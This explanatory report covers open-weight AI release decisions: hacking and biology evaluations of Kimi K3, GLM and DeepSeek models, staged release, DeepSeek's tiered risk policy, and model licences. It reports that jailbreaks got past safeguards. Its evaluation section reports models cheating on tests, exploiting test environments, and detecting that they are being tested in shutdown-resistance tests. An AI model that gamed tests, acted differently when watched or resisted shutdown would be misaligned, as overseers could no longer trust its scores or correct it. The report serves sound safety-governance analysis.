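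One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for intermediate results such as crashing the program or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

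The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5.

Step 17 is roughly halfway through the attack by number of steps, but the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The average also doesn't show the most important run, the one in ten in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The strongest US models did this six or seven times out of ten, which makes them much more reliable, but one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying after nine failures.

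The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target.

For the comparison, the testers switched off the filters around the US models so that refusals would not hide their ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not interfere with the tests. The difference in scores therefore mainly reflects a difference in ability, at least with the methods the testers used.

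Kimi K3's general benchmark scores would not have predicted such a large gap. A US official has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of a Claude model. The Decoder suggests this could explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. This is a hypothesis, and it depends on the allegation being true. Whatever the cause, a developer can't infer dangerous abilities from a model's general ranking and has to test for them separately.

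### GLM-5.2 and the wording of requests

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It did so even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The results probably differ because the testers asked for different things. CAISI also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an exploit step by step without any stated criminal aim, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

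A developer that tests only requests that state a malicious motive could report a high refusal rate for a model that will readily help with an attack if the user leaves out the motive. Stricter refusal training would also make the model refuse security staff, who make the same technical requests.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

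CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a private user would. It did not test a version with the refusals removed. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Tests of its successor, GLM-5.3, suggest that even the remaining refusals may offer little protection. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with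 Z.ai and doesn't publish its models' weights.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) separates the model from the filters around it more clearly than the other outside tests. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and could not change or veto the findings. The assessment compared the model with the previous V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

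In all five areas tested (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests, and Concordia thinks it may make tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without the relevant knowledge.

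Concordia also attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, which lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding the filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model broke safety rules much more often without the filters, but with them it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia tested.

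Concordia AI therefore warns against assuming that a model with limited abilities poses little risk once deployed. A moderately capable model that complies with nearly every request may be more useful to an unskilled criminal than a stronger model on a well-guarded service.

Even without filters, Concordia's test did not cover the worst case, because Concordia used the model through an API and did not retrain it. The model therefore kept any refusals DeepSeek had trained into it. An attacker who removed those refusals would not need jailbreaks.

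### How the results can mislead

Test results often depend on how much effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models in its hacking tests and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI did more to raise gpt-oss's hacking score, but none of the several other methods it tried added more than four percentage points, which suggests that the score was fairly close to the best the model could do with those tools. People will keep finding better tools and methods for as long as copies of a model exist, but the developer has to decide based on what it can test before release.

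The choice of benchmark can change how capable a model appears. GLM-5.2 made measurable progress on ExploitBench. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, it solved none of the long attack scenarios, although it often completed the early stages. AISI put it four months behind the leading closed models on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI found a gap of five months on the short tasks, while CAISI estimated about eight months across a wider range of abilities. These figures may all be correct, but a developer could choose the most convenient one.

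Kimi K3's overall hacking rating in the joint assessment came from ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error. Scores from different reports are also hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July report and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later, possibly because of differences in set-up.

Small samples are a particular problem for long tests, which are expensive to repeat. Suppose a model succeeds at a network attack 10% of the time. It has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, in which case the testers might report that it cannot do the task. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten runs, but its true success rate could be a few per cent or 30%.

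Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the solution to a public challenge instead of working it out. To prevent this, OpenAI blocked websites that contained answers to its hacking challenges. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating in Irregular's tests. Concordia saw DeepSeek's model search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, but found few cases where this produced a shortcut. It's not obvious how to count such behaviour in a hacking test, since finding an unintended way in is part of the skill.

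Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Concordia often saw signs of this in its tests of whether the model resists being shut down, so the filters' effect in those tests is less certain than it looks.

A score of zero can make a dangerous capability seem further away than it is. In an Anthropic test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 scored zero. Its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced about two months later, scored 4%, against 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. In the same tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Irregular's scenarios showed a similar change. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model,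 according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Tests that give credit for partial progress better show that a model is approaching a threshold.

There is no agreed standard for these tests. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units and have mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can alter models in many other ways. They worry that without common tests, developers could miss dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose.

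DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 requires "guardrail-free" testing before the company publishes a model's weights. ChinaTechNews describes this as testing with the external filters removed, which matches Concordia's test rather than OpenAI's. Because "guardrail-free" can be ambiguous, anyone relying on such a result needs to know whether the testers also removed the model's trained refusals.

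## Deciding whether to release the weights, and in what stages

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so test results can influence who gets the model only before publication. The developer also has options between keeping the model closed and publishing it in full. It can first give outsiders more limited access, or publish only part of what it has built.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
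|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | Send requests and get answers | Filter requests, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Offer hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model, on the provider's computers | Monitor the training, keep its filters, cut off access |
| Publish a smaller or partial model | Run and alter the published part | Control access to whatever it kept back |
| Open in stages | A little more at each stage | Pause or go back, until it publishes the weights |
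| Publish everything at once | Run and alter the whole model | Stop distributing it, though existing copies keep working |

Offering a model only as a hosted service preserves the most control, but customers lose much of what they want from open weights, such as keeping their data on their own machines. ChinaTechNews points out that if DeepSeek restricted its strongest models to its hosted service, companies abroad that run models locally would have to depend on earlier or less risky ones.

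Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise in which the provider keeps the weights but the customer chooses the training data, the training procedure and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Thinking Machines, which sells a service called Tinker that works this way, argues that it captures most of the benefits of openness. The company accepts that a customer could do more harm with fine-tuning than by only sending requests, but the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in its claim about the benefits, which holds better for some customers than for others. A research group that wants to adapt a model may lose very little by not having the weights, but a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company loses the main reason for choosing an open-weight model.

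### Publishing a smaller or partial model

A developer can release the weights of one model and keep a stronger one for its paid service. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, which roughly matched or trailed its closed model o3 in tests of dangerous abilities. Misusers who download the weights don't get the stronger model's abilities, and the company keeps its highest-earning product to itself.

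Developers can also publish a model with one component missing, which suits speech models because a separate component often copies the voices. When the French laboratory Kyutai published a text-to-speech model in 2025, it held back the part that turns a recording of a person into a voice the model can imitate, and supplied a collection of ready-made voices instead. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, likewise published the speech generator of MegaTTS 3 that year but not the encoder that processes a new speaker's recording.

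Businesses that use such a model for narration or customer service may not need the withheld part. But the protection lasts only until someone trains a compatible replacement, and it does nothing about other speech models that can already copy a voice. The approach is also hard to apply to language models, where no separate component holds the ability to write an exploit. The closest equivalent is the training method described earlier that confines dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

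Developers can also try to weaken a particular ability throughout the model before they publish it. Moonshot did this for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

### Thinking Machines' staged path

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer widen access in stages, using the evidence from each stage to decide on the next. A release can begin with API access for a small group of users, then move to a monitored public service, then to hosted fine-tuning, and eventually to downloadable weights.

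An early-access stage lets defenders find and patch weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company compares this to the computer security practice of telling a software vendor about a flaw privately, so that the vendor can prepare a fix before the public learns of it.

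Fine-tuning access lets vetted defenders build specialized tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Developers could also give vetted safety researchers direct access to the weights under controlled conditions. Thinking Machines argues that only the ability to study open weights let researchers discover how shallow refusal training is, so keeping every model closed would also have a downside for safety.

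The public monitored stage is meant to show how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still respond. Giving more defenders access also gives access to more people who would misuse the model, and the company presents monitoring and vetting as ways to manage that tension. It adds that the stages must move quickly enough that defenders' findings are still relevant when stronger models arrive, which happens quickly.

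The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, so completing the earlier stages does not automatically lead to publication. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough once more organizations have patched their systems.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that the proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. The company has not yet specified what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how to treat uncertain results, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without such criteria, a developer that has already decided to publish the weights could call almost any delay a staged release.

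### What Kimi K3's eleven days could show

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. This is the simplest form of staged release, with one public stage before the weights become available to download.

It gave outsiders some useful warning. UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking results on 23 July, so defenders knew before the promised date that the model could sometimes complete an attack on a small, poorly protected network. But the institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their hacking tests, and their report did not cover biology, chemistry or manipulation.

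Eleven days is long enough to check whether a model refuses obvious requests and to run a few tests of ability. A worst-case test is harder to run during the hosted stage because it requires retraining the model, which outsiders cannot do if they can only send it requests. The developer can run that test itself before launch, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but then the hosted stage adds little to it.

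Eleven days is also a short time for patching. Defenders have to use the new model to find a flaw, the software's maker has to fix it, and users have to install the fix. Some organizations take much longer than eleven days just to install the fix.

A careful criminal who knows that the weights will appear in less than two weeks has good reason to wait and run the model privately. The misuse that a developer detects by monitoring a short hosted stage may therefore come mostly from impatient or unskilled people, and finding little misuse during that stage would be weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

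Moonshot had already set a deadline for publishing the weights, and the institutes reported four days before it. A release stage can improve the decision only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel publication because of what it learns. A developer that wants a staged release to work as a safeguard would therefore do better to announce the conditions for publishing the weights than to promise a date. This has a commercial drawback, since customers planning to run the model themselves want to know when they will get it.

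Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for a similar period, two weeks, and the safeguards it strengthened in that time failed. More time does not help much if the developer spends it on safeguards that become easy to remove in the next stage.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek has gone further than Thinking Machines in writing down conditions for publishing weights. Its twelve-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* requires one approval to offer a model through the company's website and API, and a separate approval to release its weights for download.

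The separation follows from the three questions that the policy sets for every evaluation: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The third answer can differ between channels because the service has filters and the weights do not. Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek must therefore test the model without those filters.

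刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive and one that is also inclined to. The inclination matters less for a model people can download than for one on a hosted service, where the developer controls the model. Someone who has the weights can change the inclination by fine-tuning, so a finding that the model isn't inclined to deceive may not stay true for long.

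The evaluations cover four domains:

- cyberattacks, especially on a large scale
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large groups or influential decision-makers
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

DeepSeek compares the candidate model in each domain with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It assigns a separate tier for each domain instead of using overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with an unremarkable average could still be the best available at one dangerous task.

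| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Pass the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Complete a red-line analysis, reduce the risks, test without filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

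A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company bases its red lines on version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also carried out the paid assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. 观察者网 describes five kinds of red line across the four domains. Each depends on where people use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards.

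For L2 models, the policy prioritizes safeguards that still work after the weights are published. That preference is sensible, but few safeguards qualify. Of the training methods covered earlier, filtering the pretraining data lasts longest, but a developer has to make that choice long before knowing the model's tier.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore make a partial release later, after refusing to publish one version.

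DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee, which approves the publication of L2 and L3 weights, has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be organizationally independent of those that manage releases.

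After approval, DeepSeek must publish a model card, a document describing the model, with a statement that it assessed the model under the policy. The statement must name the domains covered, summarize the results, including those of any outside tests, and give the reasons for the release. These details would give customers and outside researchers specific claims to check.

### Which tier Kimi K3 would fall into

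Kimi K3's published hacking scores show how the tiers work. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for browser flaws, K3 scored 32%. The best earlier downloadable model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged about 76%. K3's score is between those two figures, so it falls into L2 for cyberattacks.

K3 again ranked between GLM-5.2 and the best US models in the simulated network attack. If Moonshot had been following DeepSeek's policy, it would have needed a red-line analysis, a test without filters and the committee's approval before publishing the model. It would also have had to consider releasing it in stages.

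The policy did not bind Moonshot, as it applies only to DeepSeek's models and did not exist in July. ExploitBench also provides limited evidence for a rating. Its tasks all concern one part of one browser, and many criminals need other skills, such as writing convincing phishing messages or finding their way around a company's systems. The network test adds some breadth, but it includes only ten runs of K3.

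The hacking result would determine only one of the four ratings. K3 could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for biology, in which case the stricter L3 rules would apply to the weights. A middling rating in a well-tested domain is therefore no substitute for testing the others.

Concordia AI found the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro weaker than the best open and closed models in every area it tested. On that evidence, the model would be in tier L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment. The stricter parts of the policy will probably begin to matter only when DeepSeek builds a model that surpasses all other open models in some dangerous ability.

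### What the policy leaves to judgement

The policy has no fixed numerical limits. A model's tier depends on which benchmarks DeepSeek chooses and which closed models it counts as leading, and a small change in either could move a borderline model to another tier. For L3, the company's experts must judge how large a safety margin is sufficient. DeepSeek will document that judgement internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish the full analysis.

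The L2 conditions also give DeepSeek discretion. It must consider a staged release but could decide against one. It must also take measures to reduce the risks, but the requirement sets no minimum reduction.

Most of the people deciding also have an interest in the result. The committee includes product and management staff, who may want to publish on schedule, and the company chooses when to bring in outsiders. Separating the evaluation and release teams gives some protection against a biased assessment, but less against a committee that accepts the risk despite an accurate one. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

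The committee could still be useful because it gives someone in the company the formal power to refuse a release and creates a record that a later investigation could examine. A developer could strengthen the committee by giving outside members a vote and publishing the reasons for each L2 and L3 decision, with the dangerous details removed.

Because the document has disappeared from DeepSeek's website, it would be premature to treat the policy as established practice before the company has applied it to a release.

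Another problem is that the tiers compare only ability, although a criminal may get more use out of a weaker open model than a stronger closed one with its filters on. The red-line analysis could account for this difference.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

DeepSeek's first tier and Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling both rely on marginal risk. If a criminal can already download a model that is better at hacking, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody, while researchers and businesses lose a useful tool.

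Ability is only part of the comparison. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". A weaker model could still add risk if it is cheaper or small enough to run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek's L1 tier could miss this risk because it compares models' abilities, not how many people can use those abilities.

Wallace and colleagues raised the usual objection to their own comparison, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that every new open model scored eight points higher than the last on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did over GLM-5.2. After six more releases, open models would score 80%, above the leading US models of July 2026. Each developer could truthfully say that it had added only eight points, but nobody would have decided whether models that score 80% should be available for download.

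The effect also appears in DeepSeek's tiers. In early July 2026, a model scoring 30% would have been L2, because GLM-5.2 was the strongest downloadable model. Once Kimi K3's weights were available, the same model would have been L1 and would no longer have needed a red-line analysis. The L3 boundary also moves, because the leading closed models keep improving.

The lower rating is often reasonable for an individual decision. After K3's release, holding back a model that scored 30% would have made little difference to a hacker who could use K3. But the rating depends on K3's release having been acceptable. If another company releases a model that is too dangerous, DeepSeek would use it as the reference and give slightly weaker models the lightest treatment.

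A developer can also count cumulative risk. DeepSeek's policy requires each risk estimate to record the severity of the harm, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. The red lines also provide a measure that need not change whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. The policy applies the red-line analysis to L2 and L3 models because only they can raise the open baseline in a domain.

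This answers the objection in principle, but the policy sets no limit on either contribution. A developer could compare each candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the human expert scores in OpenAI's biology tests, as well as with the latest competitor. The fixed baseline would show when a series of small increases had added up to a large one.

Cumulative risk does not rise in proportion to test scores, because defences change too. Thinking Machines points out that defenders already face models at least as capable as Inkling. If they respond by patching systems faster, the same hacking ability may do less harm next year. But this has to be measured, because a developer that assumes defences will keep up could justify any release.

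### A standard that does not depend on the developer

A company can assess what its own release adds, but the baseline depends on what all companies publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that this calls for common standards. It found no widely adopted rule at the time for when a developer should publish an advanced model, and noted that one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous.

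Three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Developers would open a model only with credible evidence that they could effectively mitigate its risks. Precedent and commercial pressure would not count as reasons to open it.

This places the burden of proof differently from a marginal-risk test. Under the stricter proposal, a developer could not justify a release by pointing to similar models if those models were themselves too dangerous. The developer of a very capable model would struggle to meet the requirement, since people can undo most safeguards in the weights. It would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that defences outside the model are good enough.

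The proposal also divides the work differently from DeepSeek's policy, which leaves assessing the models and defining the thresholds largely to the developer. Under the proposal, developers would build the models, AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would assess them and define the thresholds, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse.

Özcan and colleagues oppose applying the same restrictions to every open model. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a common standard could use it to exempt small models from expensive tests and focus on the few models that might provide a new dangerous ability.

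A shared standard would stop the most permissive developer from setting the baseline only if that developer had to follow it. Otherwise, developers that followed the standard would lose customers to that developer's models and still face the risks those models created. But they might slow the baseline's rise, because withholding a model that exceeds all open models in some dangerous ability keeps the baseline where it is until someone else catches up.

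## Writing the licence: forbidden uses, revenue limits and enforcement

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to choose a licence, which sets out what people may do with them. The licence reduces misuse only if people obey it or someone enforces it, because it cannot block a request the way a filter can.

Commercial releases mostly use four kinds of licence. Permissive licences allow almost anything, and use-restricted licences add a list of forbidden uses. Revenue-limited licences require large companies to negotiate a separate deal. Non-commercial licences let private users and researchers use the model for free, while businesses pay. Some licences combine these terms.

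### Permissive licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction", including by changing and selling it, as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices. Moonshot reused this wording for its earlier model Kimi K2, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Using an MIT-licensed model to commit fraud is a crime, but it doesn't breach the licence. Apache 2.0 is longer and includes a patent licence, but it doesn't forbid any uses either.

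A permissive licence also lets a distributor add its own terms. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has an MIT licence, but the chip company Nvidia offers it under its own agreement, according to Nvidia's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page. A business should therefore check the terms on the site where it downloads a model.

### Lists of forbidden uses

The best-known use-restricted licences are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, lets people copy, modify, host and sell the model, but an attachment forbids eleven uses, including exploiting children, harassing people and spreading false information to harm others.

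Anyone who shares or hosts the model or a modified version of it must include these restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision". Modified versions include new models trained on the original's outputs to imitate it.

The list does not fit the main misuse risks very well. It covers cyberattacks and weapons only through a general ban on breaking the law. It also forbids using the model to give medical advice, so a clinic could breach the licence while doing something lawful and useful.

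Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that lists the forbidden uses. The licence also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release to get Meta's permission. Companies that passed that limit later are not affected. Products built on the model must display "Built with Llama".

The licences also differ in what happens after a breach. Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. CreativeML Open RAIL-M has no such clause, and it describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. It reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no practical way to do this on a downloaded copy.

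### Google and Nvidia have dropped their restrictions

Google attached similar restrictions to its earlier Gemma models. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) still cover those models and require anyone who shares them to pass on a list of prohibited uses. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma family under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), developers can now build on the models without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

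Later Gemma 4 variants carry the same licence. One of them, CellGemma, predicts how cells respond to drugs and genetic edits (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Even a specialized biology model from a large company can therefore have a licence that forbids no uses.

Nvidia's change is more striking because its old licence directly targeted people who remove safeguards. An early version of the NVIDIA Open Model License ended the rights of anyone who bypassed or disabled a safety guardrail in the model. The October 2025 version (NVIDIA, 2025) made an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their purpose. This was sensible, since a business may have good reasons to replace a general filter with its own.

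The agreement that NVIDIA (2026) published on 2 April, the same day as Google's announcement, contains neither the guardrail clause nor the earlier requirement to follow Nvidia's ethics terms. The licence is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model, and the only limits on use come from export and trade law. Models released under Nvidia's October 2025 licence may still be subject to the guardrail clause, so users need to check which agreement applies.

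The old clause would have given Nvidia a simple ground for complaint against someone who published a modified copy and advertised that its safeguards were gone. Nvidia would not have needed to show that anyone had used the copy to cause harm. The clause would not have stopped anyone from disabling a guardrail in private.

Competition probably explains part of this move towards permissive terms. In April 2025, Willison argued that Meta's licence was becoming a liability because Llama now had strong open-weight competitors and the licence's limits could lead a developer to choose another model. DeepSeek has made the same change. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the companies that had used licences with behavioural restrictions, but the company's current models have the MIT licence.

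### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

The licence that Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K3 starts with a broad permission much like that of the MIT licence and then sets five numbered terms:

1. Users must keep the copyright and permission notices in all copies, and obey applicable laws and regulations.
2. A company in the "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months in a row.
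3. A commercial product that uses K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.
4. The second and third terms do not apply to internal use, or to people who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability for the model or its outputs.

"Model as a Service" means letting outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The term does not cover an accounting program with a built-in K3 assistant or a marketplace that only relays requests to models hosted by others.

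The $20 million limit applies to all of a company's revenue, not only revenue from K3. Under the affiliate rule, a large retailer with a subsidiary that hosts models needs Moonshot's agreement even to put K3 in its shopping app. Internal use remains free for a company of any size, provided it does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to outsiders.

None of the five terms names a harmful use. Only the requirement to obey the law bears on misuse, and users must do that anyway. The licence does not require hosts to filter requests or keep records, and it does not refer to an acceptable use policy. Its commercial terms are much more detailed than its terms on misuse.

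The second term could still help limit misuse, because it gives Moonshot a reason to negotiate with each large host. Moonshot could make filters and record-keeping a condition of the agreement. But the licence doesn't require it to do this, and Moonshot earns more if more hosts sign up.

These agreements also make hosts easier for governments to regulate. Interconnected points out that a US authority might struggle to ban a company from downloading published weights, because a court could treat the download as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is more clearly a business transaction, which the government could block on national security grounds or through sanctions. American hosts may see this as a reason to choose a model with an MIT licence.

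Devstral 2, a coding model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025, has a simpler and stricter limit. The clause that Willison quotes gives a company no rights under the licence if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The clause has no exception for internal use, and it also covers modified versions from third parties. A manufacturer earning $25 million a month could use Kimi K3 internally for free, but would need Mistral's permission to use Devstral 2 at all.

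### FLUX and the duty to filter

Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image generators, publishes some of its models for non-commercial use and sells licences to businesses. Its terms make preventing misuse a more specific duty than the other licences here do.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers private use, charitable work and testing that companies do outside their live products. Every user must either run filters against unlawful or infringing content or review the images before sharing them. The licence forbids fraud, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without the person's consent, military use, surveillance, biometric processing and bypassing the model's protections. Any breach ends the licence automatically.

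The licence is not entirely clear about whether free users may use the images commercially. One clause allows it except where the licence forbids it, but another forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". Black Forest Labs states in its model card for *FLUX.2* that commercial use of the images is allowed.

Businesses that pay for a licence have the same duty to filter or review. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) also allow Black Forest Labs to require them to use reasonable filters that it supplies or endorses. Customers must report usage data, such as the number of images they generate, or install software that does so. They must delete the model when their licence ends, or earlier if the company tells them to. The standard terms don't allow customers to resell access through an API, so a business that wants to do this has to negotiate a separate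 deal.

This puts the duty on the customer, who controls the computers that run the model. The developer also learns something from the reports about how much its paying customers use the model, though a count of images does not show what is in them.

Free users are harder to monitor. They must share contact information and accept the terms before downloading FLUX.2 from Hugging Face, and the download includes filters. The model card states that Black Forest Labs may contact "known deployers" at random to check that they use filters or manual review. The Hugging Face page showed more than 223,000 downloads in a month. The company can know only a small part of what happens to that many copies, especially since people who intend to make illegal images are unlikely to disclose it.

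### A host and a scammer under each licence

Suppose a hosting company earns $25 million a year, or about $2.1 million a month, and wants to sell API access to an open-weight model. A scammer downloads the same model and runs it on a private computer to produce material for a fake investment website.

| Licence | The host | The scammer | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | May sell access if it keeps the required notices | Breaks the law but not the licence | Act against missing notices, but not against the scam |
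| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | May sell access but must bind its customers to the forbidden uses | Breaches the bans on illegal use and harmful falsehoods | Sue the scammer, or a host that leaves out the restrictions |
| Llama 4 | May sell access if it follows the use policy and displays "Built with Llama" | Breaches the duty to obey the law | End the licence and demand deletion |
| Kimi K3 | Needs a separate agreement, because it earns over $20 million a year | Breaches the duty to obey the law | Pursue a host that has no agreement; sue the scammer |
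| Devstral 2 | May sell access, because it earns less than $20 million a month | Is far below the revenue limit | Do nothing under the revenue clause |
| FLUX non-commercial | Needs a negotiated commercial licence | Breaches the bans on fraud and commercial use, which ends the licence | Ask a web host to remove the site; demand deletion |

Moonshot would probably notice if a hosting company breached the licence. Hosts have to advertise their models to find customers, so Moonshot can search a marketplace such as OpenRouter for companies that offer K3 without an agreement. It can then calculate the fee it has lost and sue a company that it can identify and locate, and that has money to pay damages.

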